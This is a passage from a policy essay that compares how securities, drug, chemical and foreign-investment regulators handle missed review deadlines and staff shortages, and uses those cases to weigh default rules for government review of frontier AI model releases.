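Research from before the shutdown suggests that this kind of trade-off weakens reviews even when the SEC is open. IPOs and acquisitions come in unpredictable waves, but staff must keep reviewing annual and quarterly reports throughout. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, found that when deal filings surged unexpectedly, staff wrote lower-quality comment letters about those routine reports, as measured by both staff input and results.

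The design helps separate the reviewers' workload from the quality of the reports they reviewed. A sudden rush of other companies' mergers is unlikely to change how carefully a company wrote its annual report, so weaker letters probably mean that reviewers read less carefully. The separation is imperfect because deals tend to cluster when markets are rising, and companies' reporting may change then too.

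Gunny and Hermis (2020), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, studied a predictable busy period at the SEC. More than 70% of companies end their financial year in December, so their annual reports arrive together. When the SEC is busy, it sends fewer comment letters and concentrates on the most serious problems. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it relies on staff spotting those problems quickly. The study did not measure whether investors lost money as a result.

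In late 2025 the SEC had a surge of deal filings, six weeks of lost time and fewer staff. Even before the shutdown, a group of law professors who call themselves the Shadow SEC had reported longer delays and a "dramatic, and worrisome, decline" in comment letters that year. According to *SEC Review* (2025), a summary for securities lawyers, they blamed staff cuts and noted that the review programme had historically run with fewer than 300 people. Some of the decline may have resulted from policy, since the SEC's new leadership wanted to remove obstacles for companies going public.

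An AI testing body would face the same pressure if it had a deadline for testing new models but none for checking how models already in use behave. Each burst of releases would pull testers away from the existing models, and nobody outside would notice because no deadline would be missed.

### What still protected investors

Several safeguards still protected investors in the unreviewed offerings while the reviewers were furloughed. Some of these safeguards have at least a rough equivalent for AI models.

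Comments that staff had made earlier provided much of the oversight. The division had urged companies with unresolved comments to fix the problems before removing the delaying amendment, and companies with many open questions mostly held off. A lawyer at Willkie Farr & Gallagher told Bloomberg there was "a real risk" in going ahead unless very few comments remained. The closest AI equivalent is the voluntary testing that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute do before release. It's a looser check, partly because developers may keep changing a model after the tests. A company that changes its registration statement normally has to start its 20 days again, and an AI rule could likewise restart the waiting period when a developer changes its model.

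Investors could also read the documents before they bought. A company going public must normally publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, and the automatic route kept the price terms public for about three weeks. The accounts also had to be recent, so companies with a December year-end would have had to add newer figures to their second-quarter accounts after 12 November. By contrast, AI developers often publish their safety reports on the day they release a model, which gives outsiders no time to object before the release, and the test results have no expiry date.

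Investors misled by a registration statement can sue without the SEC's help. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, the company is liable for important misstatements and omissions even if it made them innocently. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, are also liable unless they can prove that they investigated properly. The Navan suit names 11 executives and directors and 14 underwriters, who together earned $36.7 million from the offering. The risk of liability gives banks a strong reason to check the documents themselves, whether or not the government is open.

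AI has no safeguard as strong as shareholder lawsuits. California forbids large frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Enforcement therefore depends on public staff and could weaken at the same time as the office that reads the incident reports. Losses are also harder to trace. A shareholder can calculate a loss from the change in share price, while someone harmed by a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

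During the shutdown, the SEC kept its power to issue stop orders and a few staff to use it, although it had paused most of its enforcement work. According to PYMNTS's *SEC Staff 'Working Expeditiously' on Filings After Government Shutdown*, Atkins told CNBC in October that the SEC had also stopped trading in eight foreign companies on Nasdaq that showed signs of manipulation. In the EU, the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model. The US government got one taken offline in June 2026, but had to use export controls. Either way, somebody must first notice the problem. A withdrawal also works only while the developer controls access, because nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded.

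The stock exchanges are a separate check on share offerings, and they normally expect a company to resolve all the SEC staff's comments before they will list its shares. During the shutdown they were willing to list companies with unresolved comments, under some conditions. Lynn, in *Corp Fin Issues Timely Post-Shutdown Guidance* (2025), expected them to return to their old practice afterwards. A private check that relies on the regulator's work is therefore a poor substitute for the regulator. The same would be true of a cloud provider or insurer that accepted any AI model a government laboratory had tested.

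Lawsuits and stop orders come after the sale, but they suit share offerings because money can repair most of the damage. A court can order a company that misled its investors to pay them back. An AI model that helps someone make a pathogen could do harm that no court can undo, so automatic approval is much riskier for AI models than it was for Navan's shares.

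## Approval only by decision: drug review

Medicines can also do harm that no court can undo, and the United States has used both default rules for them. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. Since then, the company has had to wait for FDA approval. The newer rule keeps unexamined drugs off the market when reviewers are missing, but it also delays drugs and sometimes leads to hasty reviews.

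### Sixty days under the 1938 Act

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the FDA had 60 days to respond. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the agency as a reviewer in August 1960. She recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that approval was automatic if the reviewers had no objection or if they "forgot that the 60 days had elapsed". On the 59th day the office prodded reviewers to make sure they had sent a letter if they had any concerns, but she understood that this system had failed once.

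The FDA then had twelve or thirteen medical officers to review new drugs, several of them half-time. The pay was low for a doctor and many doctors disliked desk work, so the agency relied on young physicians who worked half days while they built up a practice. Others left for drug companies, which wanted the same skills.

In September 1960 Kelsey's supervisors gave her an application from Merrell, a Cincinnati company, for the sedative thalidomide. It was one of her first assignments. She was the newest reviewer, and they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. Clarke notes in *50 Years*, an FDA history page, that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug.

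A reviewer could tell a company that its application was incomplete, but had to specify what was missing. A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey each found gaps in the thalidomide application. Many of the thirty or so doctors' reports on patients were closer to testimonials than to studies. The pharmacologist asked how much of the drug the body absorbed, since animals absorbed it poorly and might have tolerated large doses for that reason. The chemist, who read German, found mistakes in Merrell's translations. Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found that lacking too, and this cycle continued for more than a year.

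Kelsey found the most important evidence partly by luck, while browsing an issue of the *British Medical Journal* that had arrived weeks late in early 1961. A doctor had written to report painful nerve damage in the arms and feet of patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. She and her colleagues reasoned that a drug that harmed adults after a few months might harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months, and Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy. The company offered a warning label and kept calling, because it wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, when sedatives sold best. On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over a possible link with birth defects. In Europe thousands of children were born with shortened or missing limbs.

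Kelsey, who received a presidential award, called the review "a team effort", and any of the three reviewers could have held the application back, though popular accounts credit her stubbornness alone. Under the 60-day rule, they had to find good reasons again each time Merrell resubmitted, while a single lapse of attention would have put the drug on sale. Kelsey describes withdrawing an approval as a tedious procedure. A more trusting doctor with the same file might well have accepted the warning label. The FDA's day-59 reminder was a simple and sensible safeguard, but it was useful only if somebody was at work to act on it.

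### What Congress changed in 1962

Congress had argued about drug reform for years before the *Washington Post* reported the thalidomide story in 1962. Congress then passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments almost at once and unanimously. According to Clarke, the amendments gave the FDA 180 days to evaluate an application and ended automatic approval, so a company could not market a drug until the agency decided to approve it. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, keep records of harm to patients, and report that harm promptly.

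Automatic approval was one gap, and distribution before approval was another. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors without FDA approval, although the list it first gave the agency named only thirty or forty. Its sales staff presented the drug as virtually ready for approval, and doctors heard that they need not bother much with records. The FDA learned the full number in April 1962 and then had to track down every doctor. It linked ten cases of limb defects to these trial supplies and at least seven more to thalidomide obtained abroad. Kelsey did not believe the count was complete.

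A stricter default rule for sales would not have helped the ten families, because no sale was involved. Congress and the FDA closed this gap with separate rules, which since 1963 have required companies to file their plans with the FDA before testing a drug on people, and doctors to obtain patients' consent. AI developers often use a model internally or give it to selected customers before they release it, so a rule covering only public release would leave a similar gap.

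The new 180-day limit also differed from the old 60-day limit because a company gained no right to sell its drug when the time ran out. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) describes the FDA as having faced no time constraint on new drug reviews in the two decades before 1992. Throughout that period, critics complained that the agency took too long over drugs it would eventually approve. Delay also harms patients, though they are harder to identify than the children whom thalidomide injured. Thalidomide later became one of the main drugs for treating leprosy.

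In 1992 Congress responded to the complaint by passing the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies pay fees, the FDA uses them to hire reviewers, and in return it commits to target dates for its decisions. If the FDA misses a date, the drug remains unapproved. But the FDA risks losing fee income if it misses too many, which gives it a strong reason to decide on time.

### Trials that start by silence

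The FDA still uses automatic approval at an earlier stage. Before giving an unapproved drug to people, a company must file an "investigational new drug" application. The trial may go ahead 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA clears it sooner or puts it on "clinical hold" (Code of Federal Regulations, *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, 2011). FindLaw's January 2025 text of *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* has the same 30-day period, and no doctor may give the drug to a trial participant before the application takes effect.

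So the FDA's silence is enough when a few dozen volunteers try a new substance for the first time, but not when millions of patients might buy it. This difference is defensible because a trial exposes a limited number of people who have agreed to take part, the doctors running it must report serious side effects, and the FDA can stop it at any time. Some companies once asked the agency to delay holds until they had exhausted their appeals, at least where safety was not at stake. In *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA defended its procedures by pointing out that reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin. The power to stop a trial at once makes up for that short deadline.

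The regulation has no exception for a funding lapse. Trial filings require no fee, so companies can keep submitting them during a shutdown, and the 30-day period keeps running. As a safeguard, the FDA keeps its trial reviewers working with money carried over from earlier fees. If that money ran out, the agency would probably have to classify the reviewers as excepted staff, or trials would begin without anyone having read the filings.

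### Reviewing drugs during the 2025 shutdown

The FDA kept a far larger share of its staff during the 2025 shutdown than the SEC did. Eglovitch (2025), in *Shutdown*, reports that the FDA planned to keep 13,872 people, or 86%, of whom 10,740 were exempt and 3,132 were excepted. The furloughs mainly affected work without fee funding, such as routine food inspections, guidance writing and the handling of money.

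The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) contingency plan shows that whether work continues during a funding lapse depends closely on where its money comes from.

| Work | What pays for it | During a funding lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing drug applications already filed | Carried-over fees | Continues while the money lasts |
| Reviewing requests for "important clinical research" | Carried-over fees | Continues while the money lasts |
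| Accepting new applications that require a fee | New fees, which Congress has not yet released | Stops |
| Handling recalls, outbreaks, drug shortages and alarming safety reports | Annual funding | Continues with excepted staff |
| Reviewing blood, blood components for transfusion and antivenom | Annual funding | Stops, except for imminent threats to life |
| Overseeing unapproved and compounded drugs (those a pharmacy mixes to order) | Annual funding | Mostly stops |
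| Inspecting factories | Annual funding and fees | Continues for suspected problems; routine visits shrink |

The order of priority is odd if the aim is to protect patients. Work on an allergy pill could continue if its maker had paid a fee, while work on a new antivenom would stop. A regulator that relies on fees is best able to keep working where there are companies to charge.

The FDA also depends on Congress for permission to collect fees. The annual spending law must specify the fee amounts before the agency may collect them, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Without a law for fiscal 2026, the agency could spend fees it had already collected but had no authority to accept new ones, so it could not accept applications that required them. To use any fees, the FDA must also by law spend a minimum amount of ordinary public money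 on drug review each year. In fiscal 2025 the minimum was about $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million.

The carried-over money was enough to last through the shutdown. In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees, spent $1.360 billion and carried $414 million into the new year, which began on the day of the shutdown. Congress had not yet released about $78 million of that reserve. At the 2025 rate of spending, the rest would have lasted almost 13 weeks, about twice the length of the closure. The fee programme aims to hold between 10 and 14 weeks of operating costs in reserve, and the FDA raises or lowers its fees to stay within that range.

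A longer shutdown would have been less orderly, because medical devices, generic drugs and other products have separate fee programmes and reserves. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned clients in *What an FY 2026 federal government shutdown will mean for FDA* that some product areas might have to cut back before others. It added that the FDA does not generally disclose how long each programme's money would last. Companies and patients therefore could not tell which reviews would stop first.

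If a company had not yet filed, its review could not begin, and every later step, from advisory meetings to the launch, was delayed. The FDA's published results would not show this delay, because an application has no target date to miss until the agency receives it. Applications that companies held back during the closure would also tend to arrive together when the agency reopened, so their target dates would fall close together several months later.

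### Fewer staff and a growing reserve

The FDA kept 86% of its staff in 2025, compared with 77%, or 15,223 people, under the contingency plan from before President Trump took office. But the trade publication BioPharma Dive, which compared the two plans, found that the higher percentage meant 1,351 fewer people at work. The plans imply that the whole agency had shrunk from about 19,800 employees to about 16,100. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen explained that job cuts had already removed many of the posts that fees did not fund. A shutdown plan that reports only the percentage of staff retained can therefore look better after layoffs.

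Most of the loss came in the spring of 2025. According to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical review article, the FDA cut about 3,500 positions that April, more than one employee in six. Its Division of Drug Information, which handled safety reports and answered questions from doctors and the public, lost between 75% and 90% of its staff. The article also describes inspector vacancies and the agency's difficulty keeping experienced inspectors. It plausibly predicts slower detection of dangerous side effects.

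Drug fees protected FDA reviewers' salaries, but having the money was not enough to replace reviewers who left. The agency's reserve of these fees grew from $297 million to $414 million during fiscal 2025. Part of that year's fee increase was meant to pay for more reviewers to handle a rising workload, but by the end of September the agency's main drug centre had filled only one of the four posts it had created for this.

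The vacancies remained more than a year later. In September 2026, *This Week at FDA*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, noted new reporting on the agency's hiring problems. A Senate committee was also scheduling a hearing for a new commissioner at the time. In November, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) described an agency still recovering from the previous year's mass departures, which were also affecting the drug companies that depend on it.

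Even so, the FDA's own results look surprisingly good. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* measures whether the agency acted on time in at least 90% of cases for each of ten kinds of review. The agency met all ten goals for applications received in fiscal 2024, and some of those decisions must have come after the April 2025 layoffs. For fiscal 2025 it was meeting eight of the ten, and it had acted on time on every application for a wholly new drug that it had finished reviewing.

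The figures for fiscal 2025 stop on 30 September 2025, the day before the shutdown, with 1,672 submissions still under review, so they cannot reflect the closure or the vacancies of 2026. The FDA can meet a target date by turning an application down, in which case the company does more work and applies again. The agency did less well on supporting tasks, such as holding meetings and replying to companies' questions, meeting 25 of 32 goals for fiscal 2024 and 24 of 31 so far for fiscal 2025.

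The fee goals' omissions matter more. The FDA acknowledges that the goals do not cover reviewing trial filings and companies' annual reports or monitoring drugs already on sale. In these jobs, a staff shortage would do harm without causing a missed deadline. Overloaded SEC reviewers made a similar trade-off when they wrote weaker letters about routine reports during a rush of deals. Staff cuts at the FDA probably affected the work outside the fee goals most, although the good results for new drugs are not proof of that.

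Delays in follow-up studies may be a sign of strain at the FDA, which often approves a drug or device on condition that the manufacturer keeps studying it. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of these studies behind schedule, many of them years after approval. Some of the delays are too old to be explained by the 2025 cuts. But they show how hard it is to enforce a condition once the company has permission to sell and the regulator has to press it to comply. The same problem would arise if an AI developer promised to run further safety tests after releasing a model.

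The FDA has meanwhile become harder to judge from outside. When it declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. According to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026), the agency seems to have stopped publishing these letters. Without them, investors and patients have more trouble telling whether a drug is late because its evidence is weak or because the FDA is short of staff. The agency also quietly shelved a program for very fast reviews of selected drugs, launched by its former commissioner Marty Makary.

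### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Target dates make a slow regulator faster, but they may also make it careless. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) tested this by comparing new drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines with all the other new drugs it had approved since the fee law introduced deadlines. The paper checked which drugs later needed a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, or left the market for safety reasons.

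The FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its review deadline as at any other time, according to *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, an Associated Press report on CTV News. About 14% of the drugs approved close to the deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest.

The FDA disputed the data and quickly released its own statistics, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but not enough to rule out chance. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Carpenter and his co-authors rechecked their data and published a correction in July 2008. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings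 but said the FDA's records had also missed "a whole bunch". He released the raw data with a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe safety problems, against 5% of 226 others.

The link remained but weakened, from nearly five times the rate to three times. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings can change the result noticeably. This is why the two sides argued over individual drugs.

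The 2011 study by Carpenter and colleagues, which covered 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, is stronger evidence. Urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, and a pending application was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The chance of approval fell steeply after the deadline. No such peak appeared before the fee law. When the FDA moved its deadline for ordinary drugs from twelve months to ten in 1997, the surge in approvals moved with it. The difficulty of the drugs is an unlikely explanation, since it would have had to fall abruptly at the same time.

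The same authors examined the safety of drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for disease, novelty, priority status and the company's experience. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times higher for drugs approved within two months of the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times higher. Withdrawals are rare, so the larger number is based on few cases.

Drugs approved near a deadline may simply be the harder cases, if easier drugs win approval early. To test this, the authors compared them with drugs that the FDA approved after a similar time in review before deadlines existed, and the association remained. Some doubt is unavoidable because they could not assign drugs to deadlines at random. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested to them that the last steps of review suffered most, when staff and the company settle the label warnings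 and the plan for managing risks. They also accept that faster approvals might do enough good to outweigh the harm.

Regulators can rush reviews even without a legal deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that about 20% of drug approvals came in a surge before the December holidays, and that these drugs went on to cause more harm than others. They attribute this to "desk-clearing", in which regulators rush to meet internal targets at salient points in the year. Abolishing target dates would therefore not be enough to end rushed reviews.

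Under the 1938 rule, a drug could reach patients without the regulator having read its application. Now that approval is required, a staff shortage leads to late decisions, or to on-time decisions based on less careful reading. Delay is easier to correct because companies notice it at once and complain to Congress, while a rushed approval looks like a careful one until patients are hurt. A regulator with fixed target dates needs a way to postpone them when reviewers are missing, and to publish the reason. Otherwise staff will be tempted to meet the dates by reading less.

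## Choosing what happens to an AI model if its reviewer does not answer

No American law makes a developer wait for a government review before releasing an AI model, so lawmakers who wanted such a review could choose what happens if the reviewer does not answer in time. The four main options are to let the developer release the model once the deadline passes, make it wait for a decision, stop the clock while the agency is closed, or allow a limited release, with fewer users or fewer permissions, until the review is complete. Other laws contain versions of all four, and in June 2026 the US government improvised a limited release for a frontier model.

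### Release at the deadline

The EU AI Act allows automatic approval for one kind of trial, in which a company tests a high-risk AI system, such as one for screening job applicants, on real people before the system goes on sale. Under Article 60, the company sends a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan and the test "shall be understood to have been approved". In member states whose law does not allow tacit approval, the test "shall remain subject to an authorisation", so the company cannot start until the authority approves it.

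The Act limits what a company can do with such an approval. A test may run for six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. If an authority lost its staff, tests that nobody had reviewed would go ahead, but each would expose a limited group for a limited time, unlike a full public release of a frontier model. The FDA's 30-day rule for drug trials follows the same logic.

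De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, nevertheless proposes that frontier models, too, be released by default when a maximum review period expires. To keep restricting a model after that, the government would have to name its legal authority and give reasons. Every review would end in one of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

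De Mooy's proposal works well when a government delays reviews for political reasons. It works less well when nobody is at work, because outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer examined the model and found no problems or never started. Lawmakers could distinguish these cases by letting silence count only after the reviewer has confirmed in writing that testing has begun.

Releasing a model at the deadline would also be less risky if somebody could reliably stop a harmful system afterwards. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. The figure is rough because two language models coded the incidents, which vary greatly in severity. It still suggests that lawmakers should not assume a later stop will make up for a missed review.

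### Hold until a decision

In 2016, Congress began requiring a regulator's decision on each new industrial chemical, as it had for new drugs in 1962. Before then, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend this period to 180 days, but if it took no action by the end, the company could start production without having run any safety tests. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data, and that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted.

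Since the 2016 reform, the EPA has had to make a finding on every notice. The company may not start until the agency finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" or sets conditions on it. The reform kept the 90-day period, but if the EPA misses it now, the agency must refund the company's fee, and the company still has to wait for the finding.

The new rule took effect the day President Obama signed it and covered notices already under review. By early 2017, more than 600 chemicals were waiting. The EPA announced that August that it had cleared the backlog, but the delays continued. According to a 2023 GAO report, the agency typically finished its reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. GAO partly blamed poor workforce planning.

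These figures show what happens when lawmakers change the default rule without making sure the agency has enough staff to apply it. They do not prove that Congress was wrong to require a decision, since the EPA was quick before 2016 partly because it checked so little. But a slow review favours existing products, even if a new one is safer. People who could not use a new AI model would keep using the old one, which might have weaker safeguards.

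A frontier AI reviewer would handle far fewer cases than the EPA, which receives hundreds of notices a year, but each case would be harder. CAISI has only a small team. If Congress gave it the EPA's duty without more money, a few resignations could create a backlog.

### Stop the clock

By law, the deadlines for reviewing foreign investment pause during a government shutdown. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, examines whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. It has 45 days for a first review and usually another 45 for an investigation. Under a reform passed in 2018, any such deadline "shall be tolled during a lapse in appropriations". A first review that began just before the October 2025 shutdown could therefore have taken almost 90 days instead of 45.

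Pausing a review deadline during a shutdown delays a company only if the company must wait for the review. Many filings with the committee are voluntary, and a buyer with no duty to file may complete the purchase during a shutdown. Most buyers with a sensitive deal prefer to wait, because the president can later order them to sell the business. The threat of a later order would be weaker for an AI model that people can download.

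A clause like the one for foreign investment would have kept companies from using the SEC's 20-day route during the 2025 shutdown. To cover staff shortages as well, Congress could pause the review deadline whenever the number of qualified testers falls below a minimum. But an administration could then block every release by leaving posts empty.

### Limited release

Under chemicals law, a company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year can apply to the EPA for an exemption. If the agency has not acted within 30 days, the company may go ahead under the terms in its application. The EPA must still decide on larger volumes before production starts. Lawmakers could similarly let a developer release an AI model to a small number of users if the reviewer does not answer by a deadline, and require a decision before any wider release.

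On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI announced that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

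A limited release lets the developer earn some money and learn how the model behaves, while fewer people can misuse it. But one careless or malicious customer may be enough to cause a disaster, and the partners who get early access often run the infrastructure that a faulty model could damage. Someone also has to choose those partners. De Mooy notes that roughly 100 organisations had access under the government's process by August, and that nobody had published the criteria. She calls this "an industrial policy without accountability". A rule meant to work without reviewers needs fixed criteria for choosing partners, because there may be no official available to approve a list.

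Developers can also restrict what a model does instead of who uses it. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, was Claude Mythos 5 with filters that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A law could require such filters to stay on, or forbid publishing the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy), until a reviewer decides.

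| Rule | During a 43-day closure | When the office is open but short of staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at the deadline | Models go out unreviewed | Models go out with little or no review | Depends on stopping harm later |
| Hold until a decision | Every covered model waits | Models wait in a queue | Delays safe models as well |
| Stop the clock while closed | The deadline moves back 43 days | Makes no difference | Relies on a formal closure |
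| Limited release | Selected users get the model | Selected users get the model | Some harm is still possible, and someone must select the users |

### The window of up to 30 days

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, contains none of the four rules. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for "up to 30 days" before sharing them with selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

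The order does not specify what happens if the government fails to respond, when the 30 days begin, or whether officials may extend them. The window comes before release to selected partners, and the order sets no separate window before public release. One clause bars reading the section as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the developer may legally release the model whether the government objects or does not respond.

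The May draft had a 90-day window. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but both the draft and the final order excluded that approach. Analysts at Just Security argue that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Lawmakers who want models to wait for a decision would therefore have to legislate.

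A shutdown could weaken even the voluntary process. The order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", and three agencies lead the design of the framework: the Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They are funded by three different spending bills, so another lapse like Homeland Security's in the spring of 2026 would leave the others working with a depleted agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the new work. It adds that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short.

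Officials may have settled some of these points in the framework, but the public cannot check. The administration completed it in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still secret. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, could not establish which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If developers cannot show a new model to the UK's AI Security Institute until the American review ends, the most capable alternative tester cannot help while the American one is closed.

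### Two models withdrawn by export control

Perez describes how the government made Anthropic withdraw two models ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to Axios, it had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

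The government pointed to a known method of getting around the models' safeguards but published no specific finding on national security. The directive remains unpublished, and the government has not stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company then trained a new filter to block the method, and the models returned in stages. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

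The case shows that the US government can stop a model quickly without a review system, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but not that it would do so when it should. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. The response depended on which senior officials were paying attention, whereas under a routine procedure a technical finding would lead to a fixed response.

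Critics from different political camps described the result as licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI could hardly have regarded the government's request about GPT-5.6 as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the June order as a disguised, involuntary approval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the government's intervention "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

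An improvised stop is also the oversight most likely to fail during a shutdown. There is no deadline to extend and no file to hand over, and furloughed officials would not see a researcher's warning about a flaw. The reopening was also improvised, since Anthropic had to satisfy the government before restoring access but no law set out what evidence it needed to provide. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified when a stopped system could restart.

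### A wait that needs no reviewer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. The wait would apply whether or not a regulator was at work. This speed limit on AI that improves AI is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported could grow over time.

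The 60-day waiting period applies to use inside the company, not to public release. Most review proposals leave out internal use, as the drug rules before 1963 left out the thousand doctors who were handing out thalidomide samples. After 60 days the company may go ahead without a decision from anyone, even if every government tester has been at home the whole time. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems, but only if there were evaluators with access and a duty to look.

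annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, posted three weeks before Amodei's essay, has a more detailed design. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each version of the model. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the developer could not swap in a different version later. It could then use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, such as an attack by a harmful model that only the new one could counter, the auditor could allow early use for that purpose alone. A rule-making body would later confirm or revoke the exception.

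The delay would probably be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait before each new AI model could help with research postponed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. Companies would lose little because they would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on a speculative forecast of how AI research will speed up, but the reasoning is also relevant to holding back a public release, since customers could keep using the previous model too.

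### Weighing the cost of a hold

Whether to hold a model until someone has reviewed it depends on how much would be lost through the delay and how much harm the review would prevent. A simple calculation can compare the two.

Let p be the chance that a new model has a serious flaw, and L the loss that the flaw would cause if the developer released the model without review. The expected loss from releasing it is then p × L. Now suppose the developer holds the model for d days until the reviewer is back, at a cost of c per day. The review finds the flaw with probability q, and the developer fixes it. What remains is the flaw that the review missed, with an expected loss of p × (1 − q) × L, plus the cost of the delay, c × d. Holding is better if

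p × q × L > c × d

The left side is the loss the review is expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss from waiting for it.

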